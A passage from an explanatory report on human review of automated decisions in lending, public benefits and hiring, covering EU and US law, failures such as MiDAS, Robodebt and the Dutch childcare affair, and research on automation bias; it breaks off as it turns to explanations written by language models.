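An agency may therefore produce such a score only under one of Article 22's exceptions. The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not.

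The judgment also makes a nominal reviewer less useful to the industry, because a loan officer who signs whatever refusal the score suggests does not undo the automated decision the agency has already made.

But whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, while another weighs the score against income and savings and accepts half of these applicants. The agency may be making an automated decision when it sells the score to the first bank but not when it sells it to the second. It therefore has to find out how its customers use the score to know its own duties.

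The agency's staff can correct an applicant's score, but they can't make the loan.

### What the agency has to explain

In a later Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain personal data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score it showed her even indicated very good credit.

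An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that the woman could check the information.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires a credit agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the applicant can tell which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is adequate, because she could not easily understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

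For the clerk, that explanation could be "Without the missed payment, your score would have been 615." She would then know what to contest. But an agency could also say that she would have passed with an income of $90,000, which is true but wouldn't help her. A good explanation should therefore cover the factors that lowered her score the most, especially those that could be wrong.

An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law normally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. This is a gain for applicants, although it came slowly. CK had won a final ruling in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in 2025.

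### Human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive

A newer law puts the duty to review on the lender. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a consumer has a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision
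- put their own point of view to the lender
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision

The word "involves" makes this right much broader than Article 22. The applicant can still ask for a review if a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a score, so a lender cannot avoid reviews by adding an employee who simply approves the automated result.

The directive also sets rules that a reviewer can apply. The lender must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and verify it where necessary. It may not use health data or data from social networks, or rely only on the applicant's credit history. If the clerk's lender had looked only at her past payments, the reviewer would have to consider her salary too.

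A lender may approve a loan only if the borrower is likely to meet the repayments, so sympathy alone is not a sufficient reason. The preamble in the text published by the Council of the EU adds that a lender need not grant credit after a review.

The article's main weakness is that it contains almost no rules for the review itself. It sets no deadline and does not require the reviewer to have any training or authority, or to read particular documents. A lender could give the job to an employee who runs the same software again and reports the same result. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will do much for consumers.

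National governments may have limited room to fill the gaps. Loyens & Loeff's *Implementation decree CCD II and consultation on the Commission rules* explains that countries may add rules only on matters that the directive does not regulate. A country that wanted a 14-day deadline for reviews would have to argue that the directive does not regulate their timing.

Countries had to apply the new rules from November 20, 2026. The previous directive ended that day but still governs some earlier loans, according to Bandini's *European Union* (2023). Austria has a new Consumer Credit Act, and its retail association, Handelsverband, warned in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) that the changes would bring high administrative costs and arrive just before Christmas. Ireland had not published its law by May, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. If a country is late, applicants may have to rely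 on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal but gives applicants no general right to have a person review it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough, as the law firm Goodwin (2022) explains. The notice might instead list a missed payment and the applicant's short time in their job.

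The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate.

Regulators had tried to keep these notices informative when lenders used complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that a lender must give specific reasons even if it uses a complex algorithm. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a second document, in which the bureau told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately describe the case.

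The bureau withdrew both documents on May 12, 2025, along with guidance on investigating disputed credit reports, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), by NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, counts 67 withdrawn documents and notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the Act and its regulations require it, but they have less official guidance on how to do so.

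A second change affects whole groups of applicants. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, since July 21, 2026, the bureau's rules no longer recognise disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. For example, a model that marks applicants down for being new to their job might refuse many women who have just returned to work after having children. An individual review could help one of them, but a disparate-impact claim could force the lender to change the model for everyone.

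Disparate impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*), but the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing them (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Civil rights and community groups sued over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes another challenge in the District of Columbia.

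### The clerk's refusal under both systems

| | EU country that has adopted the directive | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| What the clerk learns | That the lender refused her after an automated assessment, which database it consulted and, if she asks, how the assessment worked | The main reasons, the credit score and the agency that supplied the report |
| What she can contest | Her data, the assessment and the refusal | The accuracy and completeness of her data |
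| What she can have changed | Her data, and the decision if the review succeeds | Her data, but the lender need not reconsider |

In the EU, the clerk can ask the lender for a review straight away. She says the missed payment is not hers and sends her employment contract and proof of her eleven years at the insurer. Once the lender confirms the error, her score rises to 615. The reviewer can then decide that her work history makes up for the five points she lacks, though the lender may still refuse.

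In the United States, she disputes the missed payment with the agency, waits up to a month and applies again. Her new score of 615 falls in the range that this lender sends to an underwriter, who may approve her for the same reason. But the lender chose to have a person review those applications. If it relied entirely on software, it could refuse her again, and she would have no federal right to make anyone consider her work history. Colorado's new law would let her request a review in that state, but enforcement is on hold.

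If the missed payment had lowered her score by 60 points, correcting it would have been enough, and US law would have served her almost as well. The right to human review makes the biggest difference when the data are accurate but incomplete.

### Whether loan officers improve decisions

The case against individual review is that people may be slower, less consistent and more biased than software. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019), Fuster, Plosser, Schnabl and colleagues found that technology-based lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than others, without more defaults. In *Clouded Judgment* (2016), Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura found that loan officers approved more applications on sunny days, especially where they had more discretion, although the weather that day has no bearing on whether an applicant can repay.

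In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied US government-backed loans made during the pandemic. Banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their lending procedures. Automation also made small loans cheaper to process, so the change does not come only from removing loan officers' prejudice. But the lenders bore no credit risk on these loans, so the earlier racial gap in lending is harder to explain by fear of default.

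Software can also be better than people at judging risk. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) uses an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications to people or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans were about 10% more profitable and defaulted less often, and its advantage was greatest for risky and complicated loans. This is evidence against a rule that difficult cases should always go to a person.

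However, most of this evidence concerns people who make the original decision. A reviewer who learns that a missed payment belongs to somebody else has information that the software lacked. In a 2012 study of credit reports, the Federal Trade Commission found that about one in five participants had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute, and 13% saw their score change as a result.

People can also add useful knowledge when the data are correct. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment with companies that sell to other businesses on credit. They gave some companies a slider for adjusting a model's assessments, and found that this discretion improved the results. But these companies may know their customers well, while an online lender's reviewer has usually never dealt with the applicant.

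A lender gains from reviewing refused applications only if the reviewer can tell which applicants are more likely to repay. Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 12% risk of default, and reviewing them costs $30 each, or $3,000. If the reviewer approves 50 at random, the lender can expect six defaults and a loss of $6,000 on the loans, or $9,000 including the reviews. If the reviewer uses new evidence to choose 50 people of whom only four default, the lender earns $6,000 on the loans, or $3,000 after the cost of the reviews. A reviewer who sees the same data as the software is unlikely to be able to choose better than at random. Applicants may still benefit from reviews that lose the lender money, so it makes sense for the law to require them.

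Reviewers' time is best spent checking disputed facts and reading evidence the model did not have. Bias in the model needs a separate check across many applications, because a reviewer may not notice it in a single file. In a European Commission experiment, professionals in hiring and lending followed discriminatory recommendations about as readily as fair ones.

Lenders also need to watch how staff correct data. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied a bank that left the decision to a score but paid its loan officers by lending volume. Officers re-entered applicants' details until the score passed the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts defaulted more often. A lender can make this harder by recording every change to an application and the document that supports it, and by not paying reviewers for each loan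 they approve.

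## Reviewing decisions on public benefits and help for jobseekers

A benefit claimant usually has no second agency to go to, whereas a borrower refused by one lender can try another. The benefit may also be the claimant's only income. Suppose the claims clerk is drawing unemployment benefit while she looks for work, and the agency's software marks her as having hidden some earnings. If the agency then stops her payments, she may fall behind on her rent before anyone reads her appeal. It may also demand money back, and many agencies can take it out of her wages or tax refund without suing her first.

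Because agencies have this much power over people, courts required them to act fairly long before any of them used AI.

### Hearing the claimant and checking the facts

The leading American case is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City had been ending people's welfare payments without a prior hearing. The court held that the city had to hold a hearing first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on during the dispute. The claimant must know the reasons in advance and be able to speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against her. The person who decides must not have made the original decision, must rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and must give reasons.

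These rules suit automated decisions well. If the agency's only evidence against the clerk is a fraud score that nobody can explain, an impartial official should find that the agency has no case.

Recipients of some benefits have a weaker right to a hearing before payments stop. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a hearing. Courts now weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the burden of extra procedure on the government. A high measured error rate in an automated system therefore strengthens the case for holding the hearing first.

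Gilman, a legal scholar, argues that due process developed to restrain human officials and cannot by itself control the algorithms that agencies use to find welfare fraud. Scale is part of the problem. A hearing can correct one person's case, but if an agency sends out 20,000 false accusations, most will never get a hearing because many people don't appeal.

British law puts more of the work on the official. The *Tameside* case, a dispute about schools that reached the House of Lords in 1976, established that decision-makers must take reasonable steps to get the information they need. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* calls this duty of inquiry a long-recognised part of public law. Samiul Huq applies it to AI recommendations. A benefits officer who receives a warning of likely fraud would then have to find out what the warning is based on, and whether a payslip or a phone call could settle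 the matter. But courts normally step in only when no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with the inquiries made, so a brief check might be enough.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess each system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV, people must be involved at specific points in the process and a person must make the final decision.

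The level comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and a system that scores more than half of those points reaches Level III. But if the department does well on 41 further questions, about things like consultation and data quality, 15% is deducted from the system's score. The deduction would take a system with 95 points (56%) down to about 81 (48%), moving it from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Good preparation reduces risk, but it is a poor substitute for human review in the cases that still go wrong.

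The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a clerk who approves the results. Article 22 of the GDPR creates an incentive to add such a clerk, which the directive avoids. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit.

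The main weakness is that departments rate themselves. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* provides an example. New information about people's past work leads to about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate unemployment benefits. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the "no change" cases without an officer reviewing them. The department rated this system Level I.

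The model identifies "no change" cases with 90% accuracy. If this means one in ten of the cases it closes is wrong, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid. Yet the department answered that the system would have little to no impact on people's economic interests, and that its clients, who are mostly unemployed, are not particularly vulnerable.

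Officers check a random sample and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But Level I required no notice that a system was involved, so an underpaid claimant had little reason to ask. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed requiring notice at every level. It would also make departments record each time a person overrides a system.

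### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to handle unemployment claims and detect fraud. It laid off many of the staff who had done this work. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) and court records describe how a case usually went:

1. The system compared employers' records with claimants' and flagged possible fraud.
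2. It sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people no longer had any reason to check that mailbox.
3. If the claimant did not reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, a set of fixed rules produced a finding of fraud.
4. The system sent a letter, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. It then began taking money from wages and tax refunds.

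A person should have looked at the evidence at the third step. Staff could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. But the agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 ran from start to finish without human review.

Even where staff were involved, the rules left them little to decide. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the rules required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer the questionnaire. Failure to answer is very weak evidence of fraud, particularly when the claimant may never have seen the question. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* explains that the system reopened claims from as far back as 2007 and that many letters went to old addresses.

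Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a 400% penalty, so someone who had received $10,000 owed $50,000 before interest. Kohl, who represented some of them, reports that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. That growth should have prompted someone to review some cases by hand.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counts 53,633 cases that the system flagged as fraud, while Kohl puts fraud findings above 60,000. The best-known figure, a 93% error rate, covers only the roughly 22,000 cases in an early review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff working through another 28,000 cases had reversed 47.5% of those they reviewed that year.

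By the state's final count, later in 2017, reviewers had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the system made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which a person played some part. The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, though still terrible for accusations of fraud, and staff may have handled different kinds of case.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, according to the appeal ruling on FindLaw. It kept using MiDAS, but a person now had to verify each finding.

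### Robodebt

The error in Australia's Robodebt scheme was in how it calculated income. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. From 2016, the government's system divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and truthfully reports no income for the other half. His annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that he had failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight he was out of work.

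Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, often by asking employers for pay records. The new scheme removed that step and left claimants to prove the figures wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they did not, the system used the average to calculate a debt. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

An official who only checked the system's arithmetic would have approved the man's debt, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. To find the error, the official needed his payslips. The government brought staff back into parts of the process after complaints in 2017, but it continued to use averages until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023.

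### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the system for checking childcare benefit applications failed even though officials reviewed cases. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Having a foreign nationality could raise an applicant's score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official got no information about why a score was high.

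An official in that position knows only that something may be wrong, and will probably keep asking for documents until one is missing. Under the authority's reading of the law, even a small gap could cost a parent the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 for the year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019, so appealing did not help much.

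The reviewers therefore lacked information at the start of the process and discretion at the end. Better software would not have given them discretion, and many families came under suspicion without any risk score because investigators examined whole childcare agencies. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

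### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014, Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance* explains that the profile determined which programmes a person could receive, including vocational training and apprenticeships.

The system calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Eight came from registration, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk had to fit each answer to a fixed list. For example, the clerk had to choose one of 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work.

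| Profile | Who was in it | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People with good qualifications who would probably find work soon | 2% | Limited, but could include training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who lacked some skills but seemed promising | 65% | The widest range, and most of the money |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | 33% | Very little in practice |

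The shares are from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes people in the third profile as formally excluded from most programmes, with no way to appeal against their classification. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in that profile.

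The ministry had presented the system as advisory, and clerks could reject the profile it proposed. Early statistics showed that they did so in just under one case in 100. According to AlgorithmWatch, this was because clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

A low override rate could also mean that the profiles were usually right. This seems unlikely in Poland, because 44% of job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. If 10% of profiles were wrong, clerks who overrode fewer than 1% would have corrected less than a tenth of the errors. But the override rate may understate clerks' influence. In some offices, clerks adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's wishes, and a clerk who picks a different answer from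 the list of 22 can change the profile without overriding anything.

A legal challenge ended the system, on grounds that had little to do with human review. The Human Rights Commissioner argued that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system could use. The Constitutional Court agreed in 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year.

A retraining fund that uses predictions to ration places could easily repeat Poland's mistake. People with the worst scores may gain the least from a standard course, but a rule that stops them from applying also excludes people the model has scored wrongly. If the clerk were assigned to the third profile because of her age and long time out of work, she might never learn that a bookkeeping course was available.

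### Austria's jobseeker algorithm

Austria's employment service, the AMS, designed a similar system and planned to use it nationwide from 2021. It estimated each person's chance of finding work and created three groups:

- a high group, with at least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven
- a low group, with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years
- a middle group for everyone else, who would have first call on expensive help such as training

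The model gave women lower scores, and women with caring duties lower scores still. The AMS replied that the scores reflected discrimination in the labour market. That may be accurate, but using the scores to allocate training could make the disadvantage worse.

As in Poland, an adviser would have the final say. The data protection authority doubted that this would be enough and banned the system in August 2020. A court lifted the ban, a higher court sent the case back in 2023, and the first court ruled again in September 2025. LOTI lists the safeguards that the first court counted as evidence that decisions were not solely automated. They include training advisers to make their own assessment, having people routinely check the results, keeping records, discussing the outcome with the jobseeker, and a right to independent review.

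Polish jobseekers had no right to challenge their profile or to demand that a person intervene, so the Austrian design was clearly better. But the regulator had stopped the Austrian system before its nationwide launch, so the court had to rely mainly on what the AMS said its advisers would do. Poland had also intended its clerks to have the final say. Data on how often Austrian advisers disagreed with the system in real cases would give judges a much firmer basis for deciding.

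### Repayment and compensation

Stopping a faulty system does not refund the money already taken from people. Michigan refunded many of the people it had wrongly accused, but some had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, almost nine years after the agency began to correct the system. The settlement averaged about $6,700 per person before legal fees and covered only a small fraction of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused.

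Kohl adds that the agency still treated findings as final if the claimant had missed the 30-day deadline, even if the letter never arrived, and was still taking some people's wages, though the legislature had cut the penalty from 400% to 100%. Ferguson (2023), in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, describes how an appeal court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders need not face a jury.

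Australia repaid people faster than the Netherlands did. In May 2020 the Australian government announced A$721 million in refunds, and it generally paid them without requiring anyone to apply. A class action brought another A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to add A$475 million. The Netherlands promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but parents had to apply, and officials took years to assess tens of thousands of complicated cases.

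When an agency has used the same faulty method on everyone, it should reverse all the decisions and reopen a case only where it has separate evidence. Australians did not need individual review to get back money they had paid on debts that had no legal basis, though such review made sense for working out what else a Dutch family had lost.

Compensation for lost training would be much harder to calculate. A Pole who was refused a course cannot show what job it would have led to, and agencies don't usually record courses people never took.

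### What agencies now require

In November 2023, the US Department of Labor issued guidance that, according to Kohl, prevents states from letting automated systems decide unemployment benefits without human review. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to provide human oversight, suitable staff training and a way to appeal when AI has a major effect on access to benefits. Neither would help much if reviewers had to follow rules like Michigan's, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

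Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that Michigan is now using AI on applications for another benefit, the federal food aid programme SNAP, in the hope of reducing errors. Federal law requires public employees to decide who is eligible for SNAP. They can do this properly only if they see the documents behind the AI's output and have time to read them.

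In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and says that staff always make the final decision. A claimant who disagrees with a decision can ask the department to reconsider it and then appeal to an independent tribunal. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) reports that in *Hurfurt v ICO and DWP* (2026), the processing at issue did not amount to a fully automated decision, but the department's privacy notice was inadequate. Claimants may therefore not know what the software contributed, even when a person decides their case.

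British claimants can also object when a public body uses their personal data for a public task, whether or not the decision was solely automated. LOTI explains that the body must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Somebody has to consider the objection, but that person may look only at whether the agency should use the system at all. A claimant who wants an official to read her payslips still needs to challenge the decision itself.

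## Why reviewers come to approve what the system says

A recruiter may approve almost every rejection the software proposes because she is careless, trusts the software too much, or has too little time. She may also see only the score, lack the power to change it, or get into trouble when she disagrees. An employer that fixes only one of these problems may see no improvement. For example, a course on automation bias won't help much if the recruiter still has 900 files to finish by five o'clock.

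A high approval rate may only mean that the system is usually right, so the useful evidence comes from cases where it is wrong or biased.

### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a benefits officer overlooks an underpaid claimant because the software didn't flag the file. In a commission error, a person follows the system despite contrary evidence, as when the officer accuses a claimant of fraud because the software flagged her, even though her payslips support her claim.

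Psychologists usually explain both errors by limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises this work, which began with older automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military. People give less attention to things that seem under control, as software does when it has been right all morning. This happens to experts too. According to Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output.

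Agreement with a wrong recommendation doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a stricter test that counts how often a person who was right at first switches to a wrong answer after seeing the system's output. By this test, a recruiter who would have rejected the warehouse applicant anyway was not swayed by the applicant's score of 41.

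### Too little time

A recruiter with 20 seconds per file cannot read a cover letter, whatever she thinks of the software. Hurrying may also make people more inclined to trust a system, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree on this and that the effect may depend on the task. Reviewers need extra time to review properly, but those who see no reason to doubt the score may not use it.

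The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had supposedly suggested. People were less likely to correct wrong labels if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Many offices unintentionally encourage reviewers to approve the system's decisions by making it much easier to agree than to disagree. Suppose a recruiter can confirm a rejection with one click but has to spend 15 minutes on a form to reverse it. If 45 of 900 rejected applicants deserve another chance, helping them all adds more than 11 hours to her work. This gives her a reason to agree with the software even if her manager never told her to.

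### Nothing to compare the output with

Reviewers need a reason to disagree with the system, and its output rarely includes one. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit applications did not know why a risk score was high, and the Uber staff in the Amsterdam case had not spoken to the drivers.

Giving the reviewer all the data the system used may not be enough. Organisations often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", argues that judging the predictions is harder than the original job. Staff who no longer make the decisions may also lose the skill they need to check them.

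People have a better chance when they know something the software doesn't, such as the reason for a gap in someone's work history.

### Authority and incentives

Some reviewers cannot change the result. Others have formal authority to change it but do not feel free to use it. Polish job-centre clerks, for example, rejected fewer than one profile in 100, partly because they feared trouble from supervisors.

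Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found similar caution in interviews with 13 hiring and banking professionals. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The sample of volunteers was small, but their behavior is understandable for employees.

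Reviewers also risk more blame for wrongly overruling the system than for wrongly agreeing with it. If the recruiter reinstates the man with 41 points and he performs badly, her manager can see that she ignored a warning, but if she rejects someone who would have been excellent, nobody finds out. Similarly, a fraud investigator looks worse for clearing a claimant who later proves dishonest than for forcing an innocent one to appeal.

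The evidence on authority and incentives comes mostly from interviews and from real failures such as Poland's. Laboratory experiments rarely test these causes because the participants have no supervisor and their careers are not at stake. Experiments may therefore make reviewers look more independent than they are at work.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Even a careful and independent reviewer can make decisions worse when errors are rare. Suppose an agency's software gets ten cases in every 1,000 wrong. The reviewer catches six of the ten errors but overrides 5% of the 990 correct recommendations, which is about 50 cases. The agency ends up with 54 wrong decisions instead of ten. To do more good than harm, she would have to override fewer than six of the 990 correct recommendations.

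The same reviewer would be very useful if the software got 400 of the 1,000 cases wrong. She would catch 240 of those errors and introduce 30 new ones, leaving 190.

Because errors are rare, most of her doubts will prove unfounded, which gives her an understandable reason to defer. But if she stops acting on her doubts, all ten errors get through. She also may not learn how well she is doing. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's.

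The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and equally hard to find. But one false fraud accusation can do more harm than several small overpayments, so some extra mistakes may be worth accepting to avoid one. Errors also tend to cluster, so a Michigan official who knew that unanswered questionnaires were producing false findings could have focused on those cases and done far better than someone who was equally suspicious of every file.

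### Experiments with biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people recruited online in the United States chose candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose.

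Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the simulated AI was moderately biased, participants showed roughly the same bias. When it recommended candidates of only one race, participants favoured that race in up to 90% of their choices.

The 90% figure may overstate how many people followed the AI. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people of one race and one of the other, so random choices would have favoured the same race as the AI half the time. If four in five people followed the AI and the rest ignored it, the result would be 90%. The qualified candidates were also equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing worse people. The experiment shows that a recommendation can easily sway a choice between equally good candidates, but not that people would choose a bad candidate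 over a good one because an AI recommended it.

The result is still worrying because recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates. Participants also could not easily have detected the bias from one shortlist, since an unbiased system will sometimes recommend two white men. Some people who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them anyway. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. If their reviewers see one shortlist at a time, they will probably miss most bias of this kind.

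The Joint Research Centre tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

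In 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third the generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had performed, so they had a reason to choose carefully. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

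The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They had slightly favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, and not as automation bias. This explains why the European Commission (2024) could report that overseers largely ignored the AI, while the European Commission (2025) warned that human oversight might perpetuate discrimination. A small influence can still matter a lot over many decisions.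 If it raises one group's chance in each pair from 50% to 55%, that group gets 550 of every 1,000 places and the other gets 450.

People may also follow advice selectively. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to judge teachers with the help of a prediction about the teachers' performance. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and it contradicted other evidence. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

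The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. The researchers think this may be because the experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, which had made Dutch officials unusually aware of discrimination by algorithms. The pattern was therefore found only among people who were not officials, so the experiments don't show that officials generally behave this way, though they don't rule it out.

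### Explanations written by language models

Older systems often gave reviewers a number. A language model can also write a fluent paragraph defending its recommendation, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing.

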